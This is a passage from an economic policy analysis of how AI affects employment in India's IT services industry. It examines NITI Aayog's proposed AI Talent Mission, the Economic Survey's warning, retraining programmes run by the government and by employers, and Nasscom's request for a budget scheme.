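The first and last rows come close to NITI Aayog's figures of 6 million and 10 million. With both assumptions at their midpoints, the workforce shrinks slightly. In this calculation, training adds to employment only if better-skilled staff help companies win more business. Employment falls if training just lets fewer people do the same work at a higher price each.

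Actual growth has been near the bottom of the range. In October 2026, Gaurav Vasu, the head of UnearthInsight, put it at 2 to 4 per cent. In the September quarter, revenue rose from the previous quarter by 2.3 per cent at HCLTech, 1.2 per cent at Infosys and 0.5 per cent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). At 3 per cent a year, the calculation gives 5.8 to 6.9 million workers in 2031.

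But Vasu also observed that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. If that continues, revenue per employee will not rise by 5 to 8 per cent a year, and the industry could keep its current workforce even if growth is slow. The 2026 evidence therefore supports NITI Aayog's pessimism about sales more than its assumption about staffing.

### The proposed India AI Talent Mission

NITI Aayog recommended an India AI Talent Mission to bring together training programmes it described as scattered across ministries, industry bodies and colleges. The mission would teach AI throughout the education system, attract AI researchers to India and retrain the current workforce. It would also work with the IndiaAI Mission to give people access to data and computing power.

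NITI Aayog's proposal for current workers was its least developed. In one short paragraph, it called for flexible master's and doctoral programmes in AI for people in the industry, and approved of basic AI courses through PMKVY and the government's apprenticeship scheme. It gave no budget or number of workers to retrain. A part-time master's degree could suit an experienced developer, but it would be a very large step for the testers and support agents whom NITI Aayog considered most at risk. A basic AI course would not prepare them for a new job either.

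The makeup of the roadmap's expert council may help explain this. Its members included executives from IBM, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree and the call centre company Teleperformance, but nobody from a trade union. Employers know which skills they want to hire for, but they have less reason to plan for workers they no longer need.

The government had apparently not approved the mission by early December 2026. Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere:

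- The Education to Employment and Enterprise committee has a mandate to propose ways to retrain technology professionals, but had apparently not yet done so.
- In August, Prime Minister Modi announced what Business Standard's *AI hiring rises in India, legislative mentions remain limited* (2026) called a major national mission, but its ten million places are for young people.
- The same month, NITI Aayog proposed five reforms of the whole skills system. They covered earlier skills teaching, industry participation, funding linked to results, apprenticeships and career guidance, according to Business Today's *NITI Aayog calls for overhaul of India’s skilling system* (2026).

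The part of the original proposal that concerned employed IT workers has made the least progress.

### The Economic Survey's warning

The Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, was published on 29 January 2026 and was more cautious than the roadmap. Its chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* warned that foreign companies might no longer need Indian firms for much of their work, which could hollow out the IT industry's main advantage if the industry adapted too slowly.

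The chapter used data from the United States, where companies adopted AI earlier. It estimated how non-supervisory employment in professional, business and information services moved with economic output between March 2016 and July 2025, after allowing for wages, prices and interest rates. It also tested whether this relationship changed after December 2022, when generative AI tools were becoming popular.

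The researchers found that employment in these services rose less than before when output grew, though it did not collapse. They found almost no change in the rest of the private sector. They called the process a "quiet, steady drift" and expected it to continue unless workers learned new skills.

The Survey did not claim that AI had caused the change. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could produce the same pattern in the same industries. The result is also hard to apply to India, because if American companies employed fewer people at home after moving work to Indian offices, weak hiring in the United States would be good news for Indian workers. The chapter also cited research by the Budget Lab at Yale University that found no noticeable disruption across the American labour market as a whole.

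The Economic Survey 2025-26 advised controlling the pace at which companies adopt AI, so that workers are displaced no faster than the economy can provide other jobs. It proposed an AI Economic Council to work out with companies which jobs AI will affect, where and how many. The council would then match the use of AI to the country's education and training, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council* (2026). Knowing which jobs will be affected would make retraining much easier to plan. Slowing adoption would be harder, because the IT companies' clients are mostly abroad and can take their business to countries that impose no delay.

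The Survey also described a worst case in which problems with AI investment cause a global crisis more severe than the one in 2008. It put the likelihood at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026). IT workers could then lose their jobs because clients ran out of money, and AI training would not help them much.

### Public courses open to experienced workers

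Several government programmes admit people in the middle of their careers, but the easiest to join teach the least.

| Programme | Can an experienced IT worker join? | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSkills Prime | Yes | Online courses taken at the learner's own pace |
| YUVA AI for All | Yes | A four-hour introduction |
| SOAR | Yes | Short basic courses |
| PMKVY short-term training | Mainly after losing a job | 200 to 600 hours of training for a job role |
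| PMKVY recognition of prior learning | Yes | A certificate for existing skills |
| IndiaAI fellowships | Only as a full-time student | A grant for an AI project or research |
| IndiaAI Data and AI Labs | Possibly | Courses for beginners |

FutureSkills Prime best suits people with full-time jobs, though its published results do not show how many people changed jobs after a course. A laid-off programmer could benefit from PMKVY's machine learning course, but its timetable would be difficult for anyone still employed.

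None of these programmes replaces wages lost during training. A worker with a family to support can probably manage evening classes, but several months of full-time study would require savings or a partner's income. An employer can solve this by training people while paying them.

In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told a conference on global capability centres that the government was working with industry bodies on targeted skills programmes. These centres are the Indian offices where multinational companies do their own technology and business work. The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India’s goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026) reported that he wanted colleges and companies to redesign their training. He expected AI to take over lower-level tasks while people moved to more valuable work. The article did not name the programmes or give their budget or number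 of places.

### How employers retrain their staff

IT companies can train employees who are "on the bench", or between client projects. The company pays their salaries during this time but cannot bill a client for their work. Once they have learned a new skill, the company can assign them to a project that uses it.

In 2026, TCS increased its bench, the employees not assigned to client projects. Its chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, told analysts in October that it had done so to prepare for changes in demand, and that it had also hired more subcontractors for skills it needed soon. Stricter American visa rules were another reason for using subcontractors, but hiring them still suggests that TCS was not retraining enough people in the right skills quickly enough.

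None of the five largest companies appears to publish how many testers or support agents it has retrained and moved to other work. Companies announce how many staff have taken an AI course, but those totals, like the government's, mix short and long courses. A more useful figure would be the share of workers in shrinking roles who are doing a different job for a client six months after training.

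Serious retraining is expensive. NITI Aayog cited the German engineering company Bosch, which committed €2 billion over ten years to retrain 400,000 employees, or €5,000 each. MeitY's skills scheme has about Rs 3,300 ($35) for each learner in 2026–27. NITI Aayog also described a Singapore programme that funded more than 100 AI projects at $250,000 each and trained over 200 engineers, 95 per cent of whom found jobs. That programme was small and may have selected its trainees carefully, so India should not expect the same success from a much larger one.

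### Nasscom's request for a government scheme

In June 2026 Nasscom argued that AI would strengthen India's technology services and create work in areas such as cyber security and updating clients' old systems, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution* (2026). On 23 November, in its proposal for the 2027–28 budget, Nasscom asked the government to help pay for the transition through an AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme, initially for three years.

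The scheme would fund retraining and would also fund companies to develop and sell AI products and services that they run from India. Companies could charge for these through licences, subscriptions, usage fees or payments for results, which would make them less dependent on billing by the hour.

Nasscom wanted courses linked to "supervised project deployment", so that existing employees could move into new roles while new recruits gained practical experience (Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026)). This condition is sensible because a tester who has helped build an AI system for a real client has better evidence of skill than one with only a certificate.

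Nasscom argued for public money on the grounds that companies must pay for development and retraining before they earn anything from the new work. Smaller firms find this hardest, because they have trouble borrowing, hiring specialists and releasing staff from current projects. Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* (2026) reported that Nasscom suggested shared technical facilities and joint projects for these firms.

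Nasscom did not publish a cost and left MeitY, the finance ministry and the industry to work out the funding. Trainees' wages alone could make the scheme expensive. A worker who earns Rs 1 lakh ($1,040) a month and trains for three months would cost the employer Rs 3 lakh ($3,125) in salary. For 100,000 such workers, the total would be Rs 3,000 crore ($313 million), five times the annual budget of MeitY's whole skills scheme.

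The case for subsidising retraining is stronger for small firms than for the largest ones. TCS and Infosys have operating margins above 20 per cent and could pay for retraining themselves if they expected to benefit. A subsidy might replace money they would have spent anyway. The government could limit the scheme to smaller companies, or require large ones to bear most of the cost.

Given PMKVY's record, it should pay for workers who are still in a new role a year later, not for enrolments or certificates. It could check their jobs against payroll records, but companies might still give workers new job titles without changing their work much, so inspectors would have to look at the work itself.

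Nasscom also asked for a change to the tax deduction that companies can claim for additional employees, raising the salary limit from Rs 25,000 ($260) a month to Rs 1 lakh. It said the change would cover entry-level technology jobs and pointed out that another government employment scheme already uses the higher limit. The deduction would encourage companies to recruit graduates, but a company that retrained a tester already on its payroll could not claim it for that worker, because retraining does not add an employee.

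The finance minister will probably respond when she presents the budget in February 2027. Nasscom asked only for a commitment to develop the scheme, so even if she agrees, officials will have to design it before any training can start. If it starts as slowly as the IndiaAI Mission did, most of the workers now losing their jobs would be left without help.

### Whether new AI jobs can absorb retrained workers

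On 11 May 2026 Vaishnaw told a business conference that AI jobs were increasing by almost 15 to 20 per cent, a figure he had heard from industry leaders, according to Rediff's *India's AI Job Market Sees 20% Growth* (2026). He did not say how many AI jobs there were to begin with. He asked companies to work with Nasscom to prepare people for these jobs, and acknowledged that many other parts of the IT industry would have to change.

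Later data support the growth rate. Sharma of TeamLease Digital said in October that hiring for AI, cloud, cyber security and specialised engineering roles was growing by about 16 per cent a year. AI's share of all hiring in India on LinkedIn has risen in five of the past six years. TCS reported annualised AI revenue of $3.1 billion.

But Sharma also said that IT hiring as a whole had fallen by 3 per cent. Suppose companies hired 100 people last year, 20 of them for specialised roles. This year they would hire 97, with about 23 in specialised roles and 74 in everything else, down from 80. The total would fall by three whatever the starting share of specialised roles, and workers who have been laid off must compete with graduates for the openings that remain.

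These hiring figures may understate the number of vacancies, because companies cannot fill a job if nobody has the skills. NITI Aayog cited a Nasscom estimate that India had only half the AI specialists it needed. Demand was about 800,000 to 850,000 in 2024 and was expected to pass 1.25 million in 2026, while supply was growing by 15 per cent a year. On those figures, India would be about 700,000 specialists short in 2026, many times the number of workers the largest companies have laid off. However, Nasscom is an industry body with an interest in more public training, and the government told Parliament in August that it had not assessed the shortage itself.

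Global capability centres could also hire some of the experienced workers who leave IT companies. NITI Aayog reported that about 70 per cent of new centres had AI among their top three hiring needs. In July Krishnan was less certain about the centres' growth, and said it was time to measure whether companies were really opening more of them and whether concern about AI was holding them back.

The opposing view is that AI improves faster than courses can retrain people. NITI Aayog wrote that AI was advancing faster than policy, curricula and training could adapt, and its own advice is an example. In October 2025 it suggested that first-line support agents could remain useful by moving up to second- or third-line support, which deals with harder problems. It also expected AI to have little effect on running servers and networks. A year later, Sharma's list of jobs with the heaviest layoffs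 included both second-line support and infrastructure support. An agent who followed the advice could have finished a year of retraining for second-line work just as companies were cutting those jobs.

Weak demand from clients, rather than AI, may explain part of this decline. But the example shows the risk of training people for more senior jobs when AI is becoming able to do that work too. Skills that apply to many jobs are safer, such as understanding a client's business, deciding what a system should do and checking whether AI has done it correctly. People learn these mostly through supervised work, which is a reason to prefer Nasscom's approach to another online course.

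The growth in AI hiring helps most those workers whose skills are already close to what the new roles require. A developer may need only weeks of study and a suitable project to learn to connect software to an AI model. A manual tester who has never programmed needs much longer, and Sharma warned that people losing traditional jobs may lack the skills for the new ones. For some of them, moving to another occupation that uses their knowledge of banking, insurance or retail may be more realistic than getting a job in AI.
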